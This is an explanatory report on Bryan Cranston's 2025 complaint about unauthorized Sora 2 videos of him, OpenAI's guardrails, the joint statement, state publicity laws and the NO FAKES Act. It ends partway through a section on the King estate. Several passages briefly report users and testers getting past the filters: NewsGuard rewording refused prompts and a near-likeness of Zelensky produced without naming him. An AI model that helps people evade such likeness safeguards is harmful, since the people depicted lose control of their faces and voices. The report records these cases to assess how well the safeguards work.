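# Bryan Cranston's Sora case in the debate over the NO FAKES Act

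## What happened to Bryan Cranston on Sora 2

The NO FAKES Act (Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe) is a proposed United States law that would give people a federal right over digital replicas, which are realistic computer-generated copies of their voice or appearance. Members of Congress have introduced it more than once since 2024, and the current version is S. 4591, a 2026 Senate bill.

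In October 2025 a complaint by Bryan Cranston, the actor who played Walter White in *Breaking Bad*, became part of the debate over the NO FAKES Act. Users of Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator, had made clips of him without his consent. Within three weeks of the product's launch, he and OpenAI signed a joint statement in which the company reported stronger safeguards and all the signatories endorsed the bill. People who trust companies to police their own products can point to how quickly OpenAI acted, while those who want a statute can answer that Sora 2 produced the clips even though OpenAI already had a rule against them.

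### The app and its consent feature

OpenAI released Sora 2 on September 30, 2025. The model turns a written description into a short video with matching speech and sound effects, so it can imitate how a person talks as well as how they look. The same day, OpenAI launched an iPhone social app called Sora, where people could make clips, rework one another's and scroll through a feed. Newcomers needed an invitation, and at first only people in the United States and Canada could join. The app still reached the top of the download charts in about two weeks, according to *OpenAI promises stronger protection on Sora 2 after Bryan Cranston complains* (Combs, 2025). OpenAI withdrew the app in April 2026.

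The app's main attraction was a feature that let users put themselves, or a willing friend, into generated scenes. OpenAI called it "cameos" at launch and later "characters". According to OpenAI's launch post, *Sora 2 is here* (2025), a user made one short video-and-audio recording in the app, which verified their identity and captured their face and voice. The user then chose who else could put that likeness into videos. They could withdraw permission at any time, remove any video that included their likeness, and see every such video, including other people's unpublished drafts. Presenters at the launch also described verification challenges meant to stop impersonators from enrolling someone else, as VentureBeat reported in *OpenAI debuts Sora 2 AI video generator app with sound and self-insertion*. Under this opt-in rule, a person had to agree before anyone could use their likeness.

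Those controls helped people who had enrolled, but a famous actor who had never opened the app had no recording to manage and no drafts to inspect. For such people, OpenAI relied on a separate safeguard. *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), the company's safety note for the launch, describes it in one sentence: "We also take measures to block depictions of public figures". The only exception was for public figures who used the consent feature themselves. The note also says that OpenAI checked for unsafe content in the user's written request and then in the finished video, using multiple frames and a transcript of the audio. The company acknowledged that "perfect protections are difficult" for audio.

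The *Sora 2 System Card*, the technical document OpenAI released with the model, identified nonconsensual use of likeness as a risk and listed restrictions on uploads of videos and of realistic images of people to partly address it. With those uploads restricted, a typed request was the most likely way to get a clip of an actor who had not enrolled. How well the opt-in policy protected celebrities therefore depended on how reliably a filter recognized them and refused the request.

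Copyrighted characters came under a looser rule. Axios, in *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025), reported on launch day that OpenAI gave people tight control over their own identity but left copyright owners to ask for removal, an opt-out system in which use goes ahead until the owner objects. A role like Walter White falls under both rules, because the character comes from a series that Sony Pictures Television produced but has Cranston's face. A user who asked for the character would in effect be asking for Cranston. This overlap may explain how the clips got through, though OpenAI has not published an explanation that would confirm it.

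### The clips and the complaint

The best-known clip shows a synthetic version of the late Michael Jackson taking a selfie video with Cranston's likeness, as Lee and Masunaga describe it in the Los Angeles Times story *Hollywood-AI battle heats up, as OpenAI and studios clash over copyrights*. Gizmodo's *Bryan Cranston Was Bothered by Sora 2, But Now He's Praising OpenAI* adds that Cranston appears as Walter White in a strip-mall parking lot, where the two tell viewers of Jackson's video blog that they have been hanging out. A more elaborate clip put Cranston and the rest of the main *Breaking Bad* cast in what looked like the Vietnam War.

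Going by these descriptions, both videos were silly fan fiction. Neither was sexual or defamatory, and neither was used to sell anything. For Cranston, the problem was that someone else had decided what his face and voice would do.

Accounts of who raised the alarm describe different steps in the same sequence. Ma's *OpenAI backtracks after copyright battle with Bryan Cranston and Hollywood studios* reports that United Talent Agency (UTA), which represents Cranston, spotted the Jackson clip and told both the actor and Sony Pictures Television. Cranston then took the matter to SAG-AFTRA, the union of American screen actors, broadcasters and other performers, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails*. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's national executive director, told NPR that rights holders could not feasibly find every use of their material, in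 remarks carried by MPR News (2025). A performer without Cranston's representation would have had a harder time finding the clips.

Cranston complained during a wider dispute between Hollywood and OpenAI. On October 3 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised copyright owners finer control over their characters and a possible share of revenue. On October 8 Creative Artists Agency (CAA), another of the big Hollywood agencies, publicly asked whether OpenAI believed it could simply steal the work of artists. SAG-AFTRA's leaders told members in a memo quoted by TheWrap that "Opt-out isn't consent". Most of this criticism concerned copyright. Cranston's case was narrower, and it was easier for OpenAI to settle because the company's published policy already supported his position.

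### The joint statement of October 20

Cranston, OpenAI, SAG-AFTRA, UTA, CAA and the Association of Talent Agents, the agencies' trade body, jointly issued the statement on October 20, 2025. SAG-AFTRA (2025) released the text, which is a few paragraphs long, as a press notice.

The signers began their statement by acknowledging that, during the invitation-only release, Sora 2 could produce Cranston's voice and likeness "in some outputs without consent or compensation". They did not say how many clips there were or how users had got past the filter, and they did not name any other performer who had been treated the same way.

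In the next sentence, the signers wrote that OpenAI's policy had been "from the start" to require opt-in for voice and likeness, and that the company "expressed regret for these unintentional generations". On this account, OpenAI had the right policy but enforced it badly. TheWrap reported the expression of regret as an apology, which is a little stronger than the wording.

Accounts differ on whether the rule dated "from the start". Two unnamed sources told Lee and Masunaga that OpenAI executives, in talks with studios and agencies before the launch, had said that Sora 2 would include actors unless they opted out. OpenAI denied this and said it had always meant to give actors and other public figures control. Agents gave a different account to The Hollywood Reporter, whose story The A.V. Club summarized in *Hollywood agents say Sam Altman double-crossed them*. They said the company told some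 agencies that their clients would have to opt in and others that they would have to opt out. WME, a large agency, was reportedly first told that its clients would have to opt out, and was later assured that OpenAI would not use their likenesses without permission.

The public record favors OpenAI on the narrow point of whether likeness was opt-in from the start. In its September 30 safety note, OpenAI promised to require consent for the use of a person's likeness and to block depictions of public figures. Altman's October 3 post referred to "the opt-in model for likeness" as already existing. But OpenAI may still have told agents something different in private meetings, and the agents' accounts, though anonymous, come from more than one firm. Ma read the joint October statement as OpenAI backing down and committing to opt-in for the first time. The signers left some room for that reading,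 since they called the arrangement a "new framework" a few lines after describing the policy as original.

In the statement, OpenAI said it "has strengthened guardrails" against copying people who have not opted in. Guardrails are the rules and technical filters a company uses to stop its own product from making certain outputs. OpenAI was reporting work already done, but outsiders had no description to check it against. The signers declared that all "artists, performers, and individuals" would have the right to determine how and whether anyone could simulate them. This right would cover people who are neither famous nor in a union. OpenAI also promised to respond "expeditiously" to complaints.

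The text lacks much that a lawyer would want in a settlement. It has no technical description of the new guardrails, and OpenAI gave no specifics about how it would change the app, as The Verge noted in *Bryan Cranston and SAG-AFTRA say OpenAI is taking their deepfake concerns seriously*. "Expeditiously" could mean an hour or a month. The text provides for no outside tester to check whether the filter now catches Cranston or anyone else, and it sets no penalty if the filter fails again. The signers called consent and compensation the foundation of a sustainable industry, yet they announced no payment to Cranston for the clips already made. The parties may have agreed on some of these things privately, but in public Cranston got only a description of OpenAI's policy and an assurance that the company would enforce it better.

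Cranston's own words take up two sentences of the text and are milder than the headlines around them. He said he had been "deeply concerned not just for myself, but for all performers" whose work and identity others could misuse. He was "grateful to OpenAI for its policy and for improving its guardrails", and hoped that OpenAI and other companies in the field would respect performers' right to manage the copying of their voice and likeness. In those two sentences, he accused nobody of bad faith and mentioned neither money nor the NO FAKES Act.

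All six parties signed the text endorsing the NO FAKES Act. They backed the version then before Congress, especially its goal of a national standard against using performers' voices and likenesses without permission. Altman and Sean Astin, the union's president, each added a remark in the bill's favor. Cranston can fairly be counted as a supporter because he signed, but the document's arguments for the bill come from the institutions. He appears to have said nothing further in public about the clips or the legislation.

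### The law he could have used

If the talks had failed, Cranston would have had to rely mainly on state law, because the United States had no federal right of publicity in October 2025. It still has none. Galindo (2026) reported in *Bryan Lourd Urges Congress to Pass NO FAKES Act* on November 21, 2026, that the head of CAA, which was one of the six signers, was still pressing Congress to act.

The right of publicity lets people control certain uses, chiefly commercial, of their name, voice or likeness. It is a matter of state law and varies by state. The Congressional Research Service describes some of the differences in *Artificial Intelligence Prompts Renewed Consideration of a Federal Right of Publicity*. In Delaware the right rests on court decisions alone. Some states protect gestures and mannerisms as well as name, image and voice. Judges have at times interpreted the right broadly,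 holding defendants liable for using a picture of a famous driver's race car, or a blonde robot in the role of the game-show host Vanna White. States also disagree about whether everyone has the right or only people whose identity has commercial value. Cranston would qualify under either rule, but an unknown actor might not qualify where commercial value is required.

Legal experts disagree about how much this patchwork already protects people. In a statement to a congressional subcommittee, the legal scholar Rothman (2024) called the unauthorized use of a person's name, likeness or voice "an old problem with longstanding legal protections". She argued that state publicity law, trademark and unfair-competition law, consumer protection and copyright all apply to AI, though she also saw ways federal legislation could help. The U.S. Copyright Office drew on more than 10,000 public comments for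 its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2024). According to a summary by the law firm Jenner & Block, *U.S. Copyright Office Issues "Digital Replica" Report Finding Urgent Need*, the Office found existing laws insufficient for the full range of risks from digital replicas and called for a federal statute.

The legal blog Byte Back (2026) counted eight states that had written new laws specifically for AI copies by August 2026: Tennessee, California, Illinois, New York, Utah, Arkansas, Montana and Washington. Not all of these were in force when the Cranston clips appeared. Montana's took effect on January 1, 2026, according to a table of state laws in WashU Law's *Intellectual Property*.

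California has several relevant laws, but none fits the case neatly. Two took effect at the start of 2025. AB 2602 voids certain vague contract clauses that would let a producer replace a performer's work with a digital replica, but Cranston had no contract with OpenAI. AB 1836 protects dead performers. California's older publicity statute lets people sue anyone who knowingly uses their voice or likeness in products or advertising without consent. OpenAI would presumably have replied that the generations were "unintentional", the word used in the joint statement, and that its users had asked for them. Cranston could also have sued under California's common-law right of publicity, which does not require proof that the use was knowing.

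Tennessee went further in 2024 with the Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security (ELVIS) Act. The state added voice to its existing protections and made it possible to sue the supplier of a tool as well as the person who uses it. But a claim against a supplier can succeed only if the tool's "primary purpose or function" is to produce a person's likeness or voice without authorization. Cranston would have had to show that Tennessee law applied to his case and then persuade a court that this was the main purpose of Sora 2, a general video generator. OpenAI had introduced Sora 2 with clips of Vikings going to war and a figure skater with a cat on her head.

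## The case for company guardrails, and how they held up

A lawsuit under any of those state laws would have begun after the clips were already circulating, and a later payment could not fully undo the loss of control Bryan Cranston objected to. A guardrail can work earlier. Sora 2's first filter checked a request before the model generated anything, and a separate AI model, trained to apply OpenAI's content rules, helped check the finished video. If either check stops a video of Cranston, nobody has a clip to copy to TikTok and he has nothing to sue over.

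Guardrails can also change quickly. Altman promised new controls for copyright owners three days after the launch. OpenAI stopped generating videos of Martin Luther King Jr. after sixteen days and signed the statement with Cranston after twenty. In *Sora update #1*, Altman told users to expect "a very high rate of change" and said the company would try to fix its missteps very quickly. Congress has had versions of the NO FAKES Act before it since 2024 and has passed none. A better filter also protects everyone it covers at once, including performers who could never afford a lawyer. An opt-in rule still leaves room for people who enjoy appearing in AI videos, such as the boxer and influencer Jake Paul, who let Sora users put him in theirs.

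Cranston's reaction may be the best evidence for this view. He had the money and representation to sue, but instead he accepted a promise of better enforcement and said he was grateful.

But a filter enforces whatever rule the company has chosen, and OpenAI did not have one rule for everybody.

### Three rules about consent

| Who appears in the clip | Rule at launch, September 30, 2025 | Later changes |
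|---|---|---|
| Living people | Opt-in | October 20, 2025: same rule, with a promise of stronger filters. By March 23, 2026: users may upload photos of other people if they attest to having consent |
| Copyrighted characters | Opt-out | October 3, 2025: Altman promises owners control similar to opt-in, and new filters follow |
| Dead public figures | No consent needed | By October 8, 2025: estates of the "recently deceased" may ask for a block. October 16, 2025: OpenAI extends the offer to estates generally |

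Living people had the most protection on paper, but the big talent agencies did not rely on it alone. *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that CAA and Cranston's agency, UTA, opted their clients out of Sora 2 in the week before the King announcement. If the opt-in rule had worked, they would not have needed to do this to protect their clients' faces and voices.

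OpenAI later loosened its protection for living people by relaxing its launch restrictions on uploads. *Creating with Sora safely*, OpenAI's safety note of March 23, 2026, says users could turn photos of family and friends into video after attesting that the people in them had agreed. The company applied stricter filters to these videos, watermarked them when users shared them, and kept its block on public figures, so the change did not weaken Cranston's protection. But private people now depended on the honesty of whoever held the photo, whereas the consent feature had required them to make a recording themselves. OpenAI could make this change on its own authority, as it had made the October improvements.

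OpenAI tightened its rules on copyrighted characters under pressure from companies with large legal departments. Dawn's *OpenAI halts Sora 2 from generating videos of Martin Luther King Jr* (2025) reported that Disney wrote to OpenAI in late September that it "is not required to 'opt out'" to keep its rights. Some users found that the app usually refused requests for Disney and Marvel characters, while characters from other franchises and from Japanese games and anime spread widely. Altman promised owners finer control but warned that some clips "that shouldn't" get through still might. By early November, after a complaint from a Japanese trade association, OpenAI told reporters that it had guardrails against generating well-known characters without their owners' consent.

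At first, OpenAI gave the dead the least protection. The company told PCMag that it allowed "historical figures", according to Smith (2025), in *Zelda Williams says 'stop sending me AI videos of Dad'*. Axios' *OpenAI's Sora deepfakes of Robin Williams, George Carlin spark outrage* (2025) reported on October 8 that a spokesperson then said representatives of "recently deceased" public figures could ask the company not to use their likeness, but did not say how recent that was. The King announcement eight days later dropped the word "recently", which would hardly have fit King, who died in 1968. Estates still had only an opt-out, which SAG-AFTRA's leaders had told their members was not consent.

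### King, Williams and Carlin

Cranston could complain that OpenAI had failed to enforce its own rule, but the families of dead public figures had to ask for an exception because OpenAI's rules allowed the clips.

King's estate got the clearest result. Sora users had made videos of him stealing from a grocery store and speeding away from police, and in one he made monkey noises during the "I Have a Dream" speech. His daughter Bernice King publicly asked people to stop, and the estate complained to OpenAI. Late on October 16, the company and the estate issued a joint statement. Michigan Public's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after 'disrespectful depictions'* (2025) covered it the next day. OpenAI said it was blocking depictions of King while it strengthened its guardrails for historical figures. It said there were "strong free speech interests" in depicting such people, but that public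 figures and their families should ultimately have control.

Engadget's *OpenAI suspends Sora depictions of Martin Luther King Jr* (2025) pointed out that the statement's wording implied a suspension, so OpenAI might later allow depictions of King again. Quiroz-Gutierrez could not tell from the statement who would count as a historical figure, or whether each family would have to apply separately.

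Robin Williams's daughter Zelda had spoken up ten days before the King statement. "Please, just stop sending me AI videos of Dad," she wrote on Instagram on October 6 (Axios puts it a day later), addressing the people who made and sent the clips. Within about two days, OpenAI responded to Axios with its general policy on free speech and the "recently deceased". It was unclear whether Williams, who died in August 2014, qualified. The policy was also open only to an estate's owners or authorized representatives, and a son or daughter is not always one of those.

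Kelly Carlin-McCall, daughter of the comedian George Carlin, wrote on Bluesky that she was getting daily emails about AI videos of her father. The family was trying to fight them, but "it's overwhelming, and depressing". Axios printed the same reply from OpenAI alongside her complaint. OpenAI does not appear to have announced a block specific to Williams or Carlin, though it may have agreed to one privately. From October 16, both estates could at least make a request under the broader offer.

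Cranston and the King estate each got a joint statement with OpenAI, while the Williams and Carlin families were referred to a procedure. Bargaining power is probably part of the reason, since Cranston had the backing of a union and two agencies, and King has an incorporated estate. The King clips were also uglier than most, and their racism would have embarrassed OpenAI no matter who had complained.

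None of the four cases produced a good way to deal with copies that had already left the app. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Halts Depictions of MLK After 'Disrespectful' Videos* (2025) reports that, directly beneath OpenAI's announcement of the pause, someone posted a fake video of King swearing. PetaPixel's *Robin Williams' Daughter Condemns Sora 2 AI Videos of Her Late Father* (2025) reports that clips of Williams, including fabricated advertisements and awards-show scenes, were circulating on TikTok. OpenAI agreed to take down the King videos and said it would remove other existing material that broke its new policies, according to MPR News' *Hollywood pushes OpenAI for consent*. But it could delete videos only from its own service. Its search tools could trace a video back to Sora but could not make TikTok or X remove it. Cranston or a family would have had to ask each platform to do so.

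*Forgiveness Before Permission*, an article on the University of Miami Law Review's site, mainly criticizes OpenAI's reactive approach, arguing that it leaves individuals and estates to search the internet for misuse and request removal when the company could have prevented the misuse at the start. The main argument for guardrails is that they act before a clip exists. That argument is weaker here because in all four cases OpenAI strengthened or extended its guardrails only after the clips had spread.

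### Did the filters improve?

Nobody appears to have published an independent test of Sora's likeness filter for the period after October 20, 2025, so the improvement Cranston praised rests on the word of the parties who announced it. Some related evidence exists, but none of it settles whether the filter improved.

OpenAI's own figures, which date from the launch, measure how much unsafe material its filters caught. The company collected thousands of prompts designed to defeat its safeguards and generated videos from them with a version of the model that did not refuse. The filters caught from 95.1 percent of the unsafe material for violence and gore to 99.7 percent for self-harm. They caught 98.4 percent of sexual content that used a person's likeness. OpenAI published no figure for unauthorized likenesses without nudity or violence, the category that includes the Cranston clips. Even a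 high score would not have been fully reassuring, because a filter that catches 98.4 percent of such attempts misses 16 in every 1,000, and anyone can copy even a single video that gets through.

The most careful outside test came on October 14, six days before the joint statement. Rubinson and Chomnalez (2025), in *OpenAI's Sora*, tested the app for NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online. Their team asked Sora for videos of 20 recent false news claims, rewording a request up to twice if the app refused. Sora produced 16 of the 20, 11 of them on the first attempt. The test is weak evidence about Cranston's case, however, because NewsGuard left out six claims centered on named public officials to allow for OpenAI's policy against depicting public figures.

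The same article describes a smaller but more relevant check. Sora refused requests that named the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, but on October 10 one request that did not name him produced a man who resembled him. When the analysts repeated that request from several accounts on October 15 and 16, it failed. Attempts to generate videos of Donald Trump and Elon Musk also failed. OpenAI may well have tightened the filter that week, which would support the view that companies fix such problems quickly. But there were too few requests to show how often the filter worked, and all of them came before the promise to Cranston.

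404 Media's *OpenAI Can't Fix Sora's Copyright Infringement Problem Because It Was Built With Stolen Content*, an informal press test run after OpenAI had tightened its rules on characters, found that the filters still let through a near-likeness of a living streamer. The one later independent investigation concerned children. *OpenAI's Sora 2 exposes teens to violent, racist, and harmful content*, published on November 21, 2025, by the corporate accountability group Ekō, reported that teenagers' accounts could generate videos of school shootings and self-harm in breach of OpenAI's policies. This is a reason not to take the company's descriptions of its safeguards on trust, though the investigation did not measure the likeness filter, which may have been much better by then.

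OpenAI also had a commercial reason not to filter too strictly. When it announced its first changes, it said "overmoderation is super frustrating" for users, though it accepted the need for caution while the world adjusted to the technology. Wrongly refusing a request annoys a customer straight away, while failing to block a likeness mostly harms the person depicted, who may never have opened the app.

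### Complaints from people who are not famous

On November 11, 2025, the advocacy group Public Citizen asked OpenAI to withdraw Sora 2 from the public. J.B. Branch, who wrote the letter, was unimpressed by the agreements with Cranston and the King family. "That's all well and good if you're famous," he told Ortutay and O'Brien (2025) in *OpenAI accused of 'consistent and dangerous pattern' rushing product to market*. He thought OpenAI was responding to the outrage of a very small group and preferred to release products first and apologize later. He pointed to women harassed with fetish videos that got past the app's ban on nudity.

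Any user of the Sora app could report a video, and OpenAI could remove it or penalize the account that made it. Neither step compensated the person in the video, and OpenAI offered no way to appeal its decisions to anyone outside the company.

### After Sora closed

On March 24, 2026, one day after publishing the safety note about photo uploads, OpenAI announced that it was shutting down Sora. The website and app closed on April 26. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gave September 24 as the end date for the API, which other companies used to build Sora into their own products. OpenAI wanted to use its staff and computing power elsewhere, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, put Sora's losses at roughly $1 million a day.

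Sam Gregory runs Witness, a nonprofit that works against deceptive AI. He was angry that things seemed to change only for business reasons and not because of real harm, as he told Field (2026) in *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator, civil society critiques lack of redress*. "The consequences will reverberate even if the app is gone," he said. Copies of Sora videos on other platforms did outlast the app. OpenAI also told users that it would permanently delete their Sora data, which may make it harder for someone who finds an old clip to learn who made it.

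Sora's closure shows a limit of voluntary guardrails, which cover only the products of the company that adopts them. OpenAI had promised Cranston stronger guardrails on Sora, and within about six months it decided to stop offering the product. At the time of the announcement, models from ByteDance, Kling, xAI and Google all ranked well above Sora 2 Pro on a leading comparison of video generators, and none of those companies had signed the October statement. The problem also extended beyond OpenAI and beyond video. In 2024 a fake nude image of Taylor Swift spread on X, and 404 Media traced it to Microsoft's image generator, whose filters users had evaded.

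Sora may return under other management. The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* first reported this in October 2026. OpenAI was in talks to let a new startup adapt the model and sell it to filmmakers, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026), a Chinese summary of that reporting. The startup's founders include the Hollywood executive Jeffrey Katzenberg and Bill Peebles, who used to lead the Sora team. The two sides had not settled whether the startup would receive the model's weights, the numerical values that make up the trained system. Much of OpenAI's protection for Cranston consisted of filters around the model, so a company holding the weights could run Sora with whatever filters it chose. The October 2025 statement contains no commitment that a new operator would keep OpenAI's filters.

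## The case for a federal law, and what it would have given Cranston

In the text SAG-AFTRA released of its joint statement with Bryan Cranston and OpenAI, union president Sean Astin said the case "has a positive resolution" but that the voluntary opt-in policy "must be durable". He also thanked the signers for working to put protections into law.

Astin thought a statute was still needed despite the good outcome for one actor. A federal right would bind companies that had signed no agreement and cover the platforms where copies end up. Bennett (2026), the union's general counsel, wrote in *The NO FAKES Act is urgent, carefully crafted and constitutionally sound* that generative AI had exposed "a structural gap in American law".

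### When OpenAI endorsed the bill

Sam Altman said in the joint statement that OpenAI had been "an early supporter" of the NO FAKES Act. *Senators Coons, Blackburn, Klobuchar, Tillis introduce bill to protect individuals' voices* (2024), a press release from Senator Chris Coons's office, supports that claim by listing OpenAI among the endorsers on July 31, 2024, the day the senators first introduced the bill. Anna Makanju, an OpenAI vice president, said in the release that thoughtful federal legislation "can make a difference".

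OpenAI was listed as a supporter of the bill 14 months before Sora 2 came out, so Cranston's complaint did not prompt its support. SAG-AFTRA and the talent agency CAA were on the same list, so half of the six parties to the October 2025 statement were repeating an earlier position.

OpenAI also backs the 2026 version. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, said the company was "all in", according to *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (2026), a release from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office.

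### How much the campaign relied on Cranston

SAG-AFTRA campaigned hard for the bill in 2026, but mostly used other examples. Its open letter to Congress, *Support the NO FAKES Act*, warns of scams, exploitation, false endorsements and the replacement of human performers. It asks Congress to build on the Take It Down Act, a 2025 law on nonconsensual intimate images. It does not mention Cranston or Sora. The letter had more than 16,000 signatures by the week of the Senate committee vote in June, as TheWrap reported in *SAG-AFTRA's Anti-Deepfake Bill Endorsement Draws 16,000 Signatures*.

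In its appeal to signers, the union also says that deepfakes can hurt anyone, whether "a public figure or a high school student". According to SAG-AFTRA, Fran Drescher, Astin's predecessor, used almost the same words when the senators reintroduced the bill in April 2025, so the union had settled on its main argument before Sora 2 existed.

Astin took that argument to a House Judiciary subcommittee on June 30, 2026. In his written statement, *Testimony of Sean Astin*, he asked members to imagine a performer who wakes up to find a perfect but false copy of themselves on their phone that the rest of the world is already watching. He also gave the example of a teenager humiliated by a fabricated image. He wanted every American to own their voice and likeness "as property", which is the bill's central idea, but he did not name the bill, Cranston or Sora.

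In both 2024 and 2026, the bill's sponsors cited "Heart on My Sleeve", a song made with AI copies of the voices of Drake and The Weeknd, and the case of a Baltimore school athletic director whom police arrested over a fake recording of the principal making racist remarks. In a *New York Times* essay on November 21, 2026, Bryan Lourd, the head of CAA, argued more generally that existing principles of copyright and licensing should extend to AI, according to Galindo's summary.

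Cranston's case brought the bill a joint endorsement and some publicity in October 2025, but the later campaign did not depend on it. His story may be awkward for campaigners because he is famous and well represented, and the company that made the clips responded quickly and supports the bill.

### From draft to committee approval

The sponsors released a discussion draft in October 2023, held a hearing in April 2024 and introduced the first full bill that July. They introduced another version in April 2025, which stalled in committee. On May 20, 2026, they introduced a revised bill, S. 4591, with 16 Senate sponsors, eight from each party.

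The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill on June 18, 2026, as reported in Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). Coons said the vote was unanimous in *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes*, another release from Blackburn's office. The committee replaced the entire May text with a new version, which it reported on June 24 and which appears in the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026). Some of the changes matter a great deal to the families of dead public figures.

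### What the reported bill would do

The NO FAKES Act would give everyone the right to authorize digital replicas of their own voice and visual likeness. *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*, by the law firm Manatt, describes this as a "licensable property right". Unlike the law in some states, the bill does not require a person's identity to have commercial value. During their lifetime, people could license the right but not sell it outright, and creditors could not take it in bankruptcy.

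The bill defines a digital replica as a new, computer-generated and "highly realistic" representation that is readily identifiable as a particular person. It must show the person in something they did not perform in, or materially change the character of a performance they did give. A lifelike video of Cranston would meet this definition, but a cartoon of him probably would not.

The bill also restricts the contracts people can sign. A living adult's license must be written and signed, include a reasonably specific description of the intended uses, and last no more than ten years. A minor's license can last no more than five years, ends when the minor turns 18, and needs court approval. These limits do not apply where a union agreement on digital replicas governs the license. Sora's consent feature let users allow strangers to use their likeness in almost any scene. If a court treated that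 permission as a license, it might not find the description of the intended uses specific enough.

Anyone who made an unauthorized replica available to the public could be sued, but only if they had the required knowledge or notice. The minimum award would depend on the defendant. A plaintiff could instead recover actual losses plus the defendant's profits from the replica, if that total were higher.

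| Defendant | Required knowledge or notice | Minimum award |
|---|---|---|
| Person who posts a replica | Knows it is unauthorized, or deliberately avoids knowing | $5,000 per work |
| Company that is not an online service | Same | $25,000 per work |
| Platform for user uploads that makes a good-faith effort to follow the takedown rules | Has received a valid notice or court order, or deliberately avoided receiving one | $25,000 per work |
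| Platform for user uploads that makes no such effort | Same | $5,000 per display or copy, up to $750,000 per work |

Makers of AI tools would be liable only in narrower circumstances. The tool would have to be primarily designed to copy specifically identified people without authorization, have little other commercial use, or be marketed for that purpose. The maker would be liable only if it also knew this or deliberately avoided knowing it.

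Platforms could not invoke Section 230, the federal law that generally shields websites from liability for what their users post. Section 230 has an exception for intellectual property law, and the bill classifies the new right as intellectual property.

The bill would preempt, or displace, less state law than some accounts suggest. The law firm Fenwick wrote that it would "largely preempt" the existing patchwork of laws. The reported text would displace state claims over digital replicas in expressive works, but it would keep state replica laws, both statutory and court-made, that existed on January 2, 2025. It would also keep state laws of any date on sexually explicit and election-related replicas. Tennessee's ELVIS Act and California's older publicity rights would therefore survive. The federal law would probably displace Montana's newer law where the two overlap.

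### A Cranston clip posted on another platform

Suppose the NO FAKES Act were in force and Sora were still operating. A user asks Sora for a video of Cranston as Walter White, gets a lifelike one and posts it on TikTok.

Cranston would hold the right because the face and voice are his. Sony Pictures Television might have a copyright claim over the character, but it would have no claim under this bill unless Cranston had licensed his right to the company.

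The user would be the easiest person to hold liable. Someone who asked Sora for a video of Cranston would know that it was a replica and would almost certainly know that he had not agreed to it. Labeling the clip as AI-generated would not be a defense. Unless one of the bill's speech exceptions, such as parody, covered the clip, the user would owe Cranston at least $5,000, and a court would have to award him reasonable attorney's fees. The court could add punitive damages if Cranston proved that the user knew the post was illegal.

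People who shared the video without knowing it was unauthorized could avoid liability by removing it as soon as feasible once they found out. If the original user had posted anonymously, Cranston could ask a court clerk for a subpoena ordering TikTok to identify them. He would not have to file a lawsuit first. OpenAI's October 2025 promises gave him no comparable option.

Under the bill, TikTok would have no general duty to look for replicas of Cranston. It would have to act only after he or his representative sent a written notice identifying him, locating the clip and stating a good-faith belief that no exception applied. TikTok would then have to take the clip down "as soon as is technologically and practically feasible" and tell both sides that it had done so. The bill sets no deadline in hours, so its standard is nearly as vague as OpenAI's promise to respond "expeditiously", but a court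 could enforce the bill's standard and make TikTok pay for a delay.

TikTok would also have to remove later uploads that matched the clip's digital fingerprint, a code that identifies a particular file. Cranston would then not have to report the same video every time someone reposted it. But the duty covers only copies uploaded after TikTok had processed his notice, so he would still have to find and report earlier ones. The match must also be close enough to make a mistake practically impossible. A cropped or re-edited version could go undetected, and a new Sora clip of the same scene would need a new notice. SAG-AFTRA's complaint that rights holders cannot find every use of their material would still partly apply.

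### Whether OpenAI would be liable

OpenAI would almost certainly not be liable for supplying Sora, because the model could make videos of nearly anything and OpenAI did not market it as a way to copy Cranston. The bill also includes an explicit safe harbor, under which merely providing a general-purpose tool does not make a company directly or secondarily liable for unauthorized replicas that other people publish.

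The bill also would not require OpenAI to refuse the user's request. Liability starts when someone makes a replica available to the public, so a Cranston clip that stayed in a user's private drafts would not violate it. Coons's office described the 2024 bill as covering people and companies "producing, hosting, or sharing" a replica, but the 2026 text does not make production alone a violation. OpenAI's opt-in policy is stricter because it is meant to stop the clip from being made at all. Passing the bill would therefore not turn the policy into law, although the joint statement correctly says that the policy "aligns with the principles" of the bill.

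The answer would change if the user also posted the clip in the Sora app. The app's feed consisted mainly of videos that users shared, so OpenAI would probably count as operating a platform for user uploads and have the same takedown duties as TikTok. If it ignored a valid notice from Cranston, it could be liable for the copy on its own service. The safe harbor for tools would probably not protect OpenAI, since the claim would concern its display of the video rather than its supply of the model.

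The bill would not compensate Cranston for the Sora clips of October 2025. Liability would apply only to conduct after enactment, and the law would take effect 180 days after that. If a platform kept an old clip online after receiving a notice under the new law, he could perhaps argue that continuing to display it is new conduct, but the text does not settle this.

OpenAI therefore gives up fairly little by supporting the bill. If it ran a feed like Sora's again, it would need an agent to receive complaints, a takedown process and a system for matching files. But it closed the Sora app in April 2026, less than a month before Lehane declared the company "all in". The bill would also probably prevent states from adding new claims against toolmakers over replicas in expressive works, which would be of some benefit to a company that sells AI models nationwide. OpenAI's support may still be sincere,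 but it is weak evidence that the bill would have constrained what OpenAI did with Sora 2.

Cranston's best chance of suing OpenAI over the making of the clip would still be under state law. The bill's safe harbor protects toolmakers only from liability under the bill itself, and his existing California claims would survive, with the same difficulties as before.

### The same clip with Martin Luther King Jr.

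If the TikTok video instead showed Martin Luther King Jr., who died in 1968, the user, TikTok and OpenAI would have the same duties, provided that King's estate still held an enforceable right. Cranston would have his right automatically, but the estate would have to register.

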